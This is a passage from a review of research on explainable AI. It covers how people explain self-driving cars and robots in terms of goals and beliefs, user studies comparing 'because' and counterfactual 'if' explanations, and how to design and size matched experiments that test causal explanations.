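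Citing a car's goals fits what the philosopher Daniel Dennett called the intentional stance, in which people predict a system's behaviour by treating it as a rational agent and working out what it ought to believe and want. Thellman, Silvervarg and Ziemke (2017), in *Folk-Psychological Interpretation of Human vs. Humanoid Robot Behavior*, summarise his example of a chess computer. Nobody can predict its next move from the physics of its parts, and a good chess program is too complex to predict from its design, so an opponent does better to ask which move would be best for the computer. The opponent doesn't have to believe that the computer has a mind, just as people can follow a Donald Duck cartoon without believing that Donald exists.

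### Fourteen scenes and four prompts

In the first part of the experiment, 54 people in the United States each watched seven of 14 short animations of traffic seen from above. In one, a blue car brakes hard when a ball rolls out from behind a truck, and a child follows. In another, it turns right at a corner where a building blocks its view, then stops for two pedestrians at a crossing. Viewers knew the car's destination. Half read that it was a "self-driving car" and half that it was a "car".

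They answered four prompts for each scene. The table gives a shortened answer to each prompt for the pedestrian scene, with the average rating out of 5 that other people later gave that answer.

| Prompt | What it asked for | Answer | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptive | What the car did | It turned right, waited for someone to pass and drove on | Not rated |
| Teleological | Why it did this rather than something else to reach its goal | It acted to obey traffic laws and keep the pedestrians safe | 4.80 |
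| Mechanistic | How the scene influenced it | Two pedestrians were waiting, so it stopped for them, and the sharp turn also made it slow down | 4.78 |
| Counterfactual | What changes to the scene would make it act differently | Without pedestrians, it could have sped up to the limit instead of stopping | 4.33 |

Four of the scenes match those in CEMA's user study, which also had 54 writers. The two studies probably share some of their human explanations, so they are not independent evidence.

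People often gave kinds of explanation that the prompt had not asked for. Of the 361 plain descriptions, 138 (38%) contained a phrase that Gyevnar and colleagues took as a sign of purpose. That may be an overestimate, because the phrases included "need to" and "have to", which can express necessity instead. Of the 986 usable answers to the other three prompts, 719 (73%) mixed at least two kinds of explanation.

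### How other people rated the answers

In the second part, 382 other people each watched one scene and rated 13 of the 986 answers, so each answer received five to seven ratings. They rated how satisfying, complete and detailed each answer was, and the researchers averaged these three scores to measure its quality. The raters also judged how much each answer concerned the car's goals, other road users, and the road layout or traffic laws.

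Answers to the mechanistic and teleological prompts scored higher for quality than answers to the counterfactual prompt, with coefficients of 0.10 (95% interval 0.05 to 0.14) and 0.09 (0.05 to 0.13), respectively. These differences are small compared with the differences among answers to the same prompt. In the pedestrian scene, each of the three prompts produced some answers rated about 2 and others rated above 4.

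Asking people for the car's goals (the teleological prompt) produced explanations about as good as asking for the influences on it (the mechanistic prompt). The counterfactual prompt's lower scores are weak evidence against counterfactuals, because that prompt asked for changes to the scene and added that the car's new actions need not be the best ones, whereas the other two asked for explanations. Raters then judged every answer as an explanation of why the car behaved as it did, so someone could follow the counterfactual prompt exactly and still appear to give a poor explanation. Earlier experiments on decisions made by simple rules had favoured counterfactual wording. Low effort probably doesn't explain the lower scores, because the counterfactual answers were the longest on average, at about 25 words, and longer answers generally scored higher.

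The evidence that people prefer explanations that refer to goals comes from the raters' judgements of content. Gyevnar and colleagues fitted a statistical model that predicted quality from these judgements, then removed one judgement at a time and measured the fit with the Akaike Information Criterion, where lower is better. The number was 14,262 without the judgement about goals, 14,139 without the one about road layout and laws, and 14,108 without the one about other road users. Removing the judgement about goals worsened the fit most, so reference to goals was the best predictor of quality. It was also the best predictor of whether people said an explanation helped them judge when to trust the car. Even answers to the mechanistic and counterfactual prompts scored higher when they mentioned goals.

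However, each rater judged both the content and the quality of an answer, so someone who liked an explanation may have rated it highly on everything. Since several people rated each answer, researchers could use HEADD to check whether one person's judgement of how much an answer concerns goals predicts another person's rating of its quality. The prompts themselves had little effect on trust, with a coefficient of 0.04 for both the mechanistic and the teleological prompt, and the interval for the teleological prompt included zero.

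Explanations did not detectably differ between writers who thought the car drove itself and writers who did not. Raters found as many references to goals in both sets and gave them similar scores for quality. The Bayes factors of 0.02 mean that the data were about 50 times as likely if there was no difference. But the questions about quality described the car as self-driving to every rater. The result therefore shows that people write about both kinds of car in much the same way, but it does not show whether they accept goal-based explanations equally readily for both.

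### Two counterfactuals at one crossing

If people want to hear about goals, a causal model that gives only prior causes leaves out something important. But this may be a fault of the model's variables rather than of causal models in general, because a goal is a cause if changing it would change what the car does.

Gyevnar and colleagues use the pedestrians to show that two counterfactuals about the same event can do different work. "Had they not been crossing, the car would not have stopped" identifies what made the car stop. "Had the car not stopped, it would have hit them" suggests its reason for stopping. A small causal model with invented numbers can produce both:

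- crossing = 1 if pedestrians are crossing, otherwise 0
- stop = 1 if stopping earns more reward than driving on, otherwise 0
- collision = 1 if crossing = 1 and stop = 0, otherwise 0
- reward = −100 × collision − 5 × stop

The 5 points are the cost of the delay. The table shows what happens after various interventions.

| Intervention | Reward for stopping | Reward for driving on | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
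| None | −5 | −100 | The car stops |
| Remove the pedestrians | −5 | 0 | The car drives on |
| Force the car to drive on | Not available | −100 | The car hits the pedestrians |
| Remove the penalty for collisions | −5 | 0 | The car drives on and hits the pedestrians |

Removing the pedestrians changes a cause of the decision, and the model then recomputes the decision. Forcing the car to drive on overrides the decision and shows what happens as a result. A surrogate with a single arrow from "crossing" to "stop" could answer only the question about removing the pedestrians. It would also need a variable for the collision to answer the question about driving on. Removing the penalty shows that the goal is a cause in the same sense as the pedestrians, because the car stops only if both the penalty and the pedestrians are present.

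The car would have hit the pedestrians if it had not stopped, but that doesn't prove it stopped to avoid hitting anyone. The same counterfactual would be true of a car that brakes at every marked crossing and has nothing in its program about collisions. A passenger who heard the counterfactual would probably attribute the same motive to both cars.

In *The Reasons that Agents Act*, Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) define intention in a way that separates intended outcomes from side effects. They use causal models with extra variables for an agent's decisions and for how much it values the results. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome if a different action would be just as good with that outcome guaranteed. In their example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car as well. If he would get the money anyway, he would have no reason to start the fire,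 so he intended to get the money. He would still have a reason to start it if the destruction of Alice's car were guaranteed, so that was a side effect.

At the crossing, we can test whether safety was the goal by supposing that the pedestrians will be safe whatever the car does. Driving on would then earn 0 and stopping −5, so the first car would drive on. This means it stopped to keep the pedestrians safe. The delay to a driver behind is a side effect, because if that delay were guaranteed, driving on would still earn −100 and the car would still stop. The car that brakes at every marked crossing would stop even if nobody could be hurt, so it doesn't stop to keep pedestrians safe.

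Ward and colleagues also give a version that relies only on behaviour, and apply it to learned agents and language models. It matches the version based on an agent's beliefs and values if the agent reliably chooses the best action as circumstances change, and changes its behaviour only to gain reward. The Amidar agent that had memorised its moves would not meet both conditions. A neural network that drives a car might not either, because it might keep braking for pedestrians who could not be hurt if its training never included such pedestrians. CEMA avoided this difficulty because its planner had explicit goals.

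The goal may also belong to someone other than the system. Gyevnar and colleagues suggest that a person refused credit might reasonably expect an explanation that refers to the bank's financial aims. Those aims influenced how the bank designed its model, but a surrogate fitted to the finished model would have no variable for them.

### Goals and beliefs in explanations of robots

A goal alone rarely explains an action. In the pedestrian scene, a building at first hid the crossing, and a car that had failed to detect the pedestrians would have driven on regardless of its goal. A model of the decision therefore needs one variable for the people crossing and another for what the car detected.

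Research on household robots suggests that people value both kinds of information. Kopecka, Such and Luck, in *The Role of Perception, Acceptance, and Cognition*, asked 468 people in the UK to rate explanations of 28 chores. Some gave the robot's goal, some gave the belief that prompted the action, some gave both, and some just restated the action. For preparing a meal, the belief was that it was nearly a usual mealtime. Each person rated seven explanations of each type for usefulness, from 1 to 7, which gives a maximum total of 49. The median totals were:

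- goal and belief: 42
- belief alone: 38
- goal alone: 36
- restated action: 20

People did not find explanations that gave a robot's beliefs significantly more or less useful than those that gave its goals, but they found explanations that gave both significantly more useful than either alone. This fits the finding that most explanations of cars mixed several kinds of explanation, and it counts against concluding that systems should mainly cite goals. However, the explanations that gave both contained more information, and the study measured how useful people thought the explanations were, not whether people understood the robot.

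*The Influence of Human-like Appearance on Expected Robot Explanations* (Kopecka and Such, 2025) asked 180 people to write the explanations they would expect from one of three robots, and collected 1,800 of them. For the least human-looking robot, 64% attributed some mental capacity to it, mostly perception, desire or thinking, compared with 74% for a robot that looked like a woman. These percentages don't measure how often people cited goals, because the researchers counted statements such as "The fridge was empty" as references to perception, though many people would call that an ordinary prior cause.

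Only two of the explanations mentioned an action that the robot could have taken instead. People may have had an alternative in mind without stating it, as often happens in conversation. But a system that always states the contrast would sound unlike most of these explanations. Ratings don't clearly favour stating the contrast either. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (2026) tested explanations from software agents that have explicit beliefs, desires and intentions. People preferred contrastive explanations to full ones in two scenarios and full ones in two others, and they did not rate the contrastive ones higher for quality.

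### Whether people explain machines and humans alike

Two Swedish studies compared people's explanations of humans and machines more directly. Thellman and colleagues showed 90 students pictures of either a person or a humanoid robot doing things in a kitchen, such as mopping the floor or burning a cake. The students rated how intentional the behaviour was on a seven-point scale, averaging 4.14 for the person and 4.16 for the robot. They also rated seven types of cause, including goals, for each of eight behaviours. Ratings for the person and the robot differed significantly in 12 of the 56 combinations, mostly those involving goals or personality.

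Petrovych, Thellman and Ziemke (2018), in *Human Interpretation of Goal-Directed Autonomous Car Behavior*, repeated the method with 49 people and pictures of cars, with or without a driver. Only three of the 56 combinations differed significantly, about as many as chance would produce. This agrees with the finding from HEADD, but a small study can easily miss real differences. Also, six of the 23 people who saw the driverless car did not report noticing that it had no driver.

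People agreed less about the driverless car, however. On a measure where 1 is perfect agreement, agreement on how intentional the behaviour was reached 0.96 for the human driver and 0.80 for the driverless car. Agreement on whether something in the surroundings, such as pedestrians at a crossing, had caused the behaviour was 0.64 with a driver and −0.10, or effectively none, without one. If people disagree this much about a driverless car, similar average ratings do not give a surrogate a single human explanation to match.

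### Attributing goals that a system does not have

The people who wrote the HEADD explanations were describing animations rather than the decisions of a particular driving model, so nobody could check the goals they stated against a model. Gyevnar and colleagues acknowledge that people might want different explanations if they knew more about the model. They also leave open whether citing goals helps anyone predict what a car will do. Driving is familiar, so viewers could guess sensible reasons for the car's actions. That would be harder in a less familiar domain, such as network traffic routing, one of the researchers' examples.

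People can guess wrongly even in a simple game. In the Ms. Pacman study by Towers and colleagues, 400 questions came with a description of the agent's next action, and each of the four possible goals was the correct answer to 100 of them. People chose "survive" 144 times and "lose a life" only 86 times. The researchers suspect that people preferred to believe the agent was trying to stay alive. With these descriptions, people who were more confident were less often right. A heat map of important parts of the screen also misled people. When the agent was trying to lose a life, people who saw the map most often concluded that the agent wanted to eat dots.

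People may also attribute beliefs to a machine that it cannot have. *The challenges of first- and second-order belief reasoning in explainable human-robot interaction*, by Thellman and de Graaf, describes an experiment in which 155 people watched someone try to trick a robot by moving a ball from under one cup to another while the robot looked away. When explaining what the robot did, 19% said it believed the person was deceiving it. The researchers argue that such robots can form beliefs about objects but not about what people are thinking. Participants who attributed this belief to the robot were also less willing to accept its unfair offers in a separate negotiation.

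People can correctly understand a system's goal without knowing how well the system will pursue it. Datteri (2026) argues that researchers should study whether people attribute beliefs and desires to a robot and also whether they expect it to act rationally on them. For example, a pedestrian who is told that a car aims to avoid hitting people still needs to know whether it has detected her.

Gyevnar and colleagues warn that after an accident, a company could use goal-based language to describe the car as if it were a person and draw attention away from its designers. Saying "the car wanted to avoid the pedestrian" can also encourage people to assume that it has other human abilities. A more careful explanation would be that the planner gives collisions a large penalty and had detected someone crossing. This includes the goal and the prior cause, and an engineer could check each part.

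## "Because" and "if" as ways of stating a cause

An explanation can state the same cause in two ways. Suppose an app that checks whether people are fit to drive judges Zoe to be over the legal alcohol limit. Its explanation could be that she was over the limit because she drank many units, or that she would have been under the limit if she had drunk fewer. Psychologists call the first a causal explanation and the second a counterfactual explanation, and they have tested which one people prefer and which one helps them learn more about the app. "Causal" here describes only the wording, since neither explanation has to come from a causal model.

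### One possibility or two

In *Imaginative Thought*, Byrne (2026) sets out a theory of why the wording might matter. The "because" sentence first brings to mind one possibility, the real evening in which Zoe drank many units and was over the limit. The "if" sentence brings two to mind from the start, the real evening and an imagined one in which she drank less and was under the limit. Having both gives the listener more information but takes more effort, because the listener has to remember which is real.

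According to *Causal conditionals and counterfactuals*, people who read "if there had been a triangle then there would have been a circle" later wrongly recall reading that there was no triangle and no circle.

Orenes, García-Madruga and colleagues (2019), in *The Comprehension of Counterfactual Conditionals*, tracked people's eye movements while they listened to stories. When a story included "if there had been oranges, then there would have been pears", the screen showed a picture of both fruits, a picture of both crossed out, and two pictures of other fruit. On average, listeners began to look more at the crossed-out fruit within about half a second. They didn't do this when they heard "if there are oranges, then there are pears".

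The average obscures large differences between people. Of the 63 people in the three experiments, 30 looked mainly at the fruit itself, just as they did for the plain sentence. Another 19 looked mainly at the crossed-out fruit, and only 14 divided their attention between the two. Either the theory describes only some listeners or, as Orenes and colleagues suggest, people can think about a possibility without looking at a picture of it.

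The same group's conference paper, *What do your eyes reveal about counterfactual conditionals?* (2018), directly compared "if he had arrived early, he would have bought roses" with "because he arrived early, he bought roses". The comparison is hard to interpret because, as *“Looking at” Negation* points out, a "because" sentence mentions exactly what happened, so a listener who looks at the roses may have understood the whole sentence or may just be looking at the thing it named.

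### An app for drivers

Warren, Keane and Byrne (2022), in *Features of Explainability*, tested the two wordings on 127 people with SafeLimit, an invented app that judged whether a drinker was over the limit. The app applied a standard formula to five facts: units of alcohol, body weight, length of the drinking period, gender, and whether the stomach was full or empty. Participants predicted the app's decision in 40 cases and saw the right answer after each one. One group also read an "if" explanation, such as that John would have been under the limit if he had drunk 3 units instead of 4. Another read a "because" explanation, such as "John is over the limit because he drank 4 units". A control group read only that John was over the limit. Everyone then predicted 40 new cases without feedback or explanations.

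The table gives each group's accuracy over both parts, along with its total scores on two questionnaires that run from 8 to 40.

| Explanation | Correct predictions | Satisfaction | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| "If" | 63.6% | 27.8 | 26.2 |
| "Because" | 61.4% | 22.8 | 20.2 |
| Decision only | 59.0% | 25.9 | 23.1 |

The "if" group predicted significantly better than the control group (p = 0.003), but not significantly better than the "because" group (p = 0.245). These two explanation groups differed by fewer than two correct predictions out of 80. Yet people were significantly more satisfied with the "if" explanations than with the "because" explanations (p = 0.002) and trusted the app more (p < 0.001). Satisfaction and trust were lower with "because" explanations than with no explanation, but not significantly.

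The "if" explanation gave participants more information than the "because" explanation. They could already see in a table that John had drunk 4 units, so "because he drank 4 units" only pointed to one of the numbers. The "if" sentence added that 3 units would have been few enough, which shows roughly where the limit lies for someone like John. Warren and colleagues think this difference may be why people liked the "because" sentences less.

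Counterfactuals may still have a small benefit for accuracy. The thesis *User-centred Counterfactual Explanations for Explainable AI* (2024) covers three experiments on this question, with 127, 136 and 211 people, and concludes that counterfactuals "slightly improve upon" causal explanations.

### Four experiments with closer wording

Byrne and a colleague then ran four experiments in which neither sentence gave the other value. For example, one group read that Zoe was under the limit because she drank few units, and another read that she would have been over it if she had drunk more. Half the participants worked with the alcohol app, and the other half with an invented chemical safety app that had the same cases and arithmetic under unfamiliar names. Units of alcohol became pH, and a full or empty stomach became a "PNEC rating" of EC50 or EC10.

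Participants rated how helpful each of 16 explanations was, then judged 16 new cases without explanations. In two experiments, they predicted the AI's decision. In the other two, they imagined that the details described them and decided whether they would drive, or handle the chemical. The table shows how often their answers matched the AI's; guessing would give 50%.

| Experiment | People | AI's decisions | Task | Alcohol | Chemicals |
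|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 177 | Correct | Predict the AI | 66% | 56% |
| Second | 173 | Correct | Decide for oneself | 63% | 57% |
| Third | 184 | Always wrong | Predict the AI | 42% | 52% |
| Fourth | 186 | Always wrong | Decide for oneself | 43% | 53% |

In the first experiment, people found the "if" explanations more helpful for both alcohol and chemicals (p < 0.001). But the two groups predicted the AI equally well (p = 0.71) and were equally confident.

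The theory of two possibilities would explain the preference, but so would another difference in the wording. The "if" sentences used comparisons such as "more" and "fewer", while the "because" sentences used "many" and "few". All the cases were close to the limit, so 4 units might be many for a light person and few for a heavy one. A reader who doesn't know what counts as many learns little from the word, but can always learn from "fewer" which direction would have helped.

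In the second experiment, the difference in helpfulness was no longer significant (p = 0.068), but people who had read "if" explanations made decisions that matched the AI's slightly more often (p = 0.03). The published confidence intervals imply an advantage of about 3.5 percentage points, or roughly half a decision in 16. The "if" group did better on eight of the 16 cases and the "because" group on six, with little difference on the other two.

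In safe cases, where the person was under the limit or the chemical was harmless, the "if" group was about 15 points more accurate than the "because" group. In unsafe cases, the "because" group was about 8 points more accurate. The researchers suggest that explanations help most when they mention the bad outcome, which "if" explanations do in safe cases ("would have been over the limit") and "because" explanations do in unsafe ones.

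Some of the "if" group's advantage may have come from being more willing to take the risk. The correct answer was to drive in safe cases and not to drive in unsafe ones, so the same figures show that this group chose to drive more often in both, by about 15 points in safe cases and 8 points in unsafe ones. They did distinguish safe cases from unsafe ones slightly better, but a designer of a real drink-driving app would probably care more about the increase in unsafe cases than the one in safe cases.

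The researchers argue that counterfactuals help with people's own decisions because people use them to plan what to do next time. That may be right, but finding a significant effect in one experiment and no significant effect in another doesn't establish that the effects differ, especially when the significant one is so small.

### When the AI was always wrong

For the last two experiments, the researchers reversed every decision and every explanation. For example, the app now judged people to be under the limit because they had drunk on an empty stomach. These explanations described the app accurately, even though they were false about alcohol. Anyone who believed them could have predicted the app's decisions by expecting the opposite of what common sense suggests.

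People did not do this. In the third experiment, they matched the alcohol app's decisions only 42% of the time, so they were mostly predicting what it ought to have decided. They were more confident in these predictions than in those about the chemical app, even though they rated the alcohol app's explanations much less helpful. They had no knowledge of chemicals that they could use to spot the chemical app's errors, and they predicted its decisions about as well as by guessing.

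In the fourth experiment, people deciding whether to drive went against the AI app 57% of the time, and those decisions were correct according to the real formula. Familiarity with alcohol therefore protected them from bad advice, though it had also made them worse at predicting the app.

The wording did not significantly affect helpfulness, accuracy or confidence in either experiment. Readers seem to prefer "if" explanations only when the explanations make sense to them. For example, "asthma lowered the prediction" was true of the pneumonia model but contradicts what doctors know, so rephrasing it as "the predicted risk would have been higher if the patient had not had asthma" would probably not make a doctor more willing to use it.

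### Preferences in a smart home

Trapp, Sadeghi and Vogelsang (2025), in *From Facts to Foils*, compared the two wordings as explanations of rule-based automation in homes and offices, such as a rule that turns on a lamp after 5 p.m. They showed 17 people, recruited through personal contacts, six scenes in which the automation did something puzzling. For each scene, participants ranked a "because" explanation, an "if" explanation and no explanation.

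Neither wording won overall. People ranked "because" explanations first slightly more often, but they also ranked them last more often. Preferences varied with the situation and the person:

| Situation or person | Preferred wording |
|---|---|
| The user is short of time | "Because" |
| The user wants an explanation and wants to change what is happening | "If" |
| The explanation suggests something the user can do | "If" |
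| The user generally likes short explanations that offer solutions | "If" |
| The user generally likes longer explanations that give reasons | "Because" |

On a five-point scale, participants rated the language of "because" explanations 4.24 and that of "if" explanations 2.94. They rated the content almost equally, at 3.53 and 3.65. The low language score may be due more to the program, which filled in a fixed template, than to the "if" form. One explanation it produced was that the air conditioning would be off if the door had been open for over ten minutes and not all the windows were closed. Trapp and colleagues suggest using language models to improve the sentences.

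These results are useful mainly as ideas to test. The paper reports no significance tests, and its text and its list of explanations are inconsistent about which scenes allowed the user to act. It describes a scene about a door that stays locked until 8:30 as one where the user could act, and the scene with the air conditioning as one where nothing could be changed. In some scenes, the two explanations also cited different things. One explanation was that a speaker stayed off "because no rule was executed", while the other was that it would be on if there were no meeting, which is more informative however it is worded.

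### Liking an explanation and learning from it

Byrne's overview concludes that people rate counterfactual explanations higher than matched causal ones, but that both improve people's predictions by about the same amount. Warren and colleagues compare this to the illusion of explanatory depth, in which people overestimate how well they understand the mechanisms behind everyday things. An explanation that strengthens the illusion could raise people's trust in a system without improving their understanding of how it behaves.

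Counterfactuals can also persuade people when there is nothing to learn. Byrne describes experiments with a problem about a disease expected to kill 600 people. One programme would save 200 for certain. The other has a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and otherwise saves nobody, so on average the two save the same number. After people had made the usual choice, an AI recommended the opposite, and only a fifth to a quarter of them switched. When the AI added that the outcome in earlier cases would have been worse with the programme they had chosen, a third to nearly a half switched. The matching "because" explanation did not seem to have this effect. Switching was not unreasonable, since the AI claimed a record of past results, but people did not need to understand how the AI worked to be persuaded.

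People rate explanations that use "if" more highly, but in an experiment that Warren and colleagues cite, people thinking about an imagined bad event produced twice as many causal explanations as counterfactual thoughts. A designer who wants a system to sound like a person would therefore mostly use "because", while one who wants high ratings would use "if". A designer who wants accurate predictions has little reason to prefer either.

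### One model behind both sentences

Warren and colleagues built both kinds of explanation the same way, by changing one feature of a case in steps until the app's decision flipped. The "if" sentence gave the new value of that feature, and the "because" sentence gave the old one. Every "because" explanation was therefore produced by a counterfactual calculation, even though it didn't mention one.

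The experiments can guide the wording of a causal surrogate's answers. They are not evidence that a system needs a surrogate, because both groups received explanations from the same formula. To show that causal structure helps, an experiment would have to vary the structure and the wording independently.

The wording does affect how much an error in the causal model matters. In the first loan example, the applicant needed a much smaller raise if her savings would have grown with her salary than if they would not. "You were refused because your salary was too low" is consistent with either assumption. "You would have been approved with a salary of $86,000" is much more useful to her, but it is false if the bank's causal graph is wrong about her savings.

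### Why counterfactuals did worse for cars

In the study of self-driving cars, people rated answers to the counterfactual prompt lower than answers about the car's goals or the influences on it. One likely reason is that the car, unlike SafeLimit, has goals. A passenger who hears that the car would not have stopped without the pedestrians still has to infer that it was trying not to hit them. SafeLimit compares a number with a limit, so a reader who knows what would have changed the result understands most of the decision.

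The alcohol app also gave readers far fewer alternatives to consider than a traffic scene does. It listed five features, and each "if" sentence changed one of them. Even with five features, people in Warren and colleagues' experiment predicted best when asked to consider gender or a full stomach, which had two possible values each, and worst when asked to consider weight or drinking time, which had dozens. A traffic scene has no fixed list of features. Someone asked what would have made the car act differently might imagine moving a truck, removing a child or changing the speed limit, and the reader has to work out why that change matters.

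Another difference is that the researchers wrote the app's explanations in pairs about the same feature, while people wrote the explanations of the cars freely. Byrne describes experiments in which "if" and "because" led people to name different causes. In one, a friend can win chocolates by solving a multiplication problem in her head within 30 seconds. She picks one of two sealed envelopes, finds a hard problem inside and fails. People completing "it wouldn't have happened if…" tended to say "she had chosen the other envelope". Those completing "it happened because…" cited things outside her control, such as the time limit, as often as things within it. The low ratings for counterfactuals about cars may therefore reflect what people mentioned as well as how they phrased it.

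The two lines of research differ in all these ways at once, so they can't show which difference matters most. But the envelope result suggests that a system that changes a surrogate's answer from "because" to "if" may also need to select a different cause, preferably one that somebody could have changed.

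## What a test of the claim would need

The experiments on "because" and "if" varied the wording of explanations, not the model behind them. Other experiments used causal models or interventions on the system, but changed several things at once. The table shows whether each study tested people's understanding of the system, their approval of it or its explanations, or both.

| Study | Compared with | People | Tested | Left uncontrolled |
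|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarCraft II agent, Madumal and colleagues | No explanation; relevant variables | 120 | Understanding, approval | Goals, contrasts, type of diagram |
| StarCraft II agent, distal explanations | No explanation; causal explanations | 90 | Understanding, approval | Thresholds and later actions always came together |
| StarCraft II teammate, CAMEL | The same players without explanations | Not reported | Understanding, game scores | Practice; no rival explanation |
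| Amidar agents, Druce and colleagues | No explanation | 18 | Understanding, approval | Training time; no causal surrogate |
| MicroRTS agent, *CausalXRL* | SHAP feature weights | 8 | Understanding, approval | Access to earlier states; no ratings of SHAP |
| Self-driving car, CEMA | Explanations by people | 200 | Approval | Writers saw only a video; no non-causal system |
| Alcohol app, Warren and colleagues | "Because"; decision only | 127 | Understanding, approval | "If" sentences gave more information |

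A test would need to give each group the same amount of training. People who saw explanations of the Amidar agents first had about 15 minutes of training with numerous examples, while the others had less than five. The extra training could have changed their ratings by itself.

None of these studies measured resemblance, the third meaning of "human-like". The distal explanations and CausalXRL studies collected people's own accounts but did not report how closely the system's explanations matched them.

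The studies also do not show how much of the benefit comes from familiar concepts. In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025) studied networks that first predict named features, such as the total of a blackjack hand, and then use them to choose an output. In their experiments, 104 people played blackjack with advice from one such network, and 12 people with expertise in dermatology diagnosed skin conditions with advice from another. Showing the named features led people to agree with the network more often, but did not make them significantly more accurate. A causal surrogate with named variables could also make people agree more often, even if its causal links contributed nothing.

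### Changing only the causal structure

The safety deposit box makes it possible to write explanations that differ in almost nothing else. In that example, large savings lead both to a box and to a loan, and the box has no effect on the bank's decision. Three explanations of one approval might be:

- The bank approved the loan because she had large savings.
- The bank approved the loan because she had a deposit box.
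- The bank approved the loan because she had no other debts.

A causal model would produce the sentence about savings, and a model based on correlations could produce the one about the box. The sentence about debts is plausible but false, because the bank's rule doesn't use debts. All three have the same form and nearly the same length, and none mentions a goal. An experiment could apply this kind of matching to a more complicated system:

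1. Researchers choose a system whose true causes they know, perhaps because they planted some of them, as the CAMEL team did with its faulty soldiers.
2. They fit a causal and a non-causal surrogate to the same variables and records. Both should predict the system's ordinary outputs about equally well, so that neither has an advantage just from fitting better.
3. They use the same rule to select causes from each surrogate and the same templates to write the sentences. Either both sets of explanations mention the system's goal or neither does.
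4. They give the same variables and records to a group of people, who explain the same cases in their own words.
5. They randomly assign other people to read causal, non-causal, human or false explanations, or none.

The cases should include some where common sense suggests the true cause and some where it doesn't. For example, when soldiers stop attacking because the player has an odd number of them, an explanation can't match both what people would say and what the system does. A good causal surrogate should then score badly for resemblance to human explanations and well for understanding. If every case agreed with common sense, the experiment couldn't separate resemblance from understanding.

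To measure resemblance without treating one person's answer as the standard, researchers could score each explanation by the share of human writers who cited the same cause. Suppose 60% cite savings, 30% cite salary and 10% cite the box. An explanation that cites savings scores 0.6. A randomly chosen human explanation scores 0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1², or 0.46, on average, so a system that averages 0.46 matches a typical person.

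Measuring approval requires blind ratings, because knowing that an explanation came from the car seems to have raised CEMA's ratings. Measuring understanding requires asking people to predict what the system will do after researchers change a case. For example, researchers could give a deposit box to a customer with $25,000 in savings and ask whether the bank will now approve her. They would find the correct answer by running the system on the changed case. Someone who read an explanation that cited savings should predict a refusal, while someone whose explanation cited the box may predict an approval.

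If people rate the false explanations as highly as the causal ones, the ratings measure plausibility. If people who read the false explanations predict as well as those who read the causal ones, common sense is probably enough to answer the questions.

### An example of matching

Deng, Zou and colleagues (2026) show how much of this matching is practical. They compared two ways of putting a causal graph into words, a direct explanation and a story with fictional characters. A program wrote both versions from the same list of every arrow, number and limit of the model. The team then used fixed rules to check each text for missing facts, wrong directions and unsupported causal claims, and a researcher read the stories. Paired texts differed in length by 5% to 10%.

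Deng and colleagues randomly assigned 240 people to read either the direct text or the story, then asked them six questions about cause and effect. Average accuracy was 87.9% with the direct text and 91.5% with the story, but the main analysis found no reliable difference. The questions were too easy to reveal much, since 77% of people got all six right. Deng and colleagues also acknowledge that the texts still differed in terminology, the order of events, how prominent some facts were, and the goals that the story gave its characters.

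Both texts described the same causal model, so the study did not test whether causal structure helps. It does show that researchers can match facts and length closely, but that wording and goals are harder to match. If causal models help mainly by making goals and contrasts easy to state, an experiment that equalises these will miss the benefit. A developer choosing between two complete systems would need to compare them without matching their explanations first.

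### How many people it would take

The StarCraft II study gives a rough idea of the sample size. Madumal and colleagues published a 95% interval for each difference between groups but no standard deviation. Every interval extends about 1.87 points either side of its estimate. With four groups of 30, and a correction for comparing every pair, that distance should be

3.69 × standard deviation / √30

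The standard deviation is therefore about 2.8 points. Causal explanations beat relevant-variable explanations by 1.97 points, which is a standardised effect of about 0.7. For an 80% chance of detecting an effect of size *d* with the usual 5% threshold,

people per group ≈ 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / *d*²

Detecting an effect of 0.7 standard deviations requires about 32 people per group, close to the 30 in the study. But the interval for this difference runs from 0.1 to 3.8 points, or about 0.04 to 1.4 standard deviations, so the true effect could be much smaller.

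A matched comparison should show a smaller effect, because it removes the differences in goals, contrasts and diagrams. Detecting an effect of 0.2 would require about 390 people in each of the two groups. With 30 per group, researchers would detect it about 12% of the time. The difference in total scores between the stories and the direct texts was 0.16, which would require about 600 people per group to detect.

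An effect of 0.2 is about a quarter of an extra correct prediction out of eight. Researchers could detect it with fewer people by asking each person more questions. If everyone in the StarCraft study had the same 60% chance of making each prediction correctly, luck alone would give the scores a standard deviation of 2 × √(8 × 0.6 × 0.4), or about 2.8, so much of the variation may have been luck. If it all was, asking 32 questions instead of eight would double the standardised effect to 0.4 and reduce the number of people needed to about 98 per group. Real differences in ability would make this reduction smaller, and people may tire of answering.

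### What satisfaction and trust scales pick up

Many studies use standard questionnaires. Madumal and colleagues took their five-point scales for satisfaction and trust from a 2018 paper by Hoffman and colleagues, and *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* uses the same source for trust. Participants in the BDI study also rated how much they trust technology in general, which helps separate their view of one system from their usual attitude. Furby and colleagues used the System Causability Scale, on which people rate how well a system's outputs answer the question "why".

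A shared scale makes studies easier to compare, but things other than the explanation can affect the scores. *Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do* (2025) measured trust with a questionnaire called TiA. Scores rose above the baseline when people were given explanations as rules, pictures or ordinary language. Across the formats, people also scored higher for familiarity and for their general readiness to trust automation. An explanation of one system shouldn't change that readiness much, so some of the rise may have come from using the system or answering the questions again.

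The wording of the questionnaires matters too. Every statement in the Amidar questionnaires was positive, so anyone inclined to agree with statements would have given high scores. This is a particular problem for the satisfaction questionnaire, because only people who had seen explanations answered it. Druce and colleagues compared the average score of 3.53 with the scale's midpoint of 3, not with another group's score.

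### Explanations with nothing in them

The idea of a placebo explanation, one that gives no useful information, comes from an experiment by the psychologist Ellen Langer and colleagues. In it, someone asked to go ahead of people at a library photocopier. When the request was for only five pages, 60% of people agreed when given no reason, 94% when told the person was in a rush, and 93% when the reason was "because I have to make copies".

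Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, tested placebo explanations with an app that recommends meals. Thirty people used it to plan a diet for an imagined mother who dislikes salad, and the app recommended salad for lunch. The placebo group read, for example, that the app needed the mother's details because the algorithm required them. Trust ratings were similar for the placebo and "real" explanations, and mostly higher than with no explanation. Four of the ten people in each of these two groups chose the salad, while nobody in the group without an explanation did.

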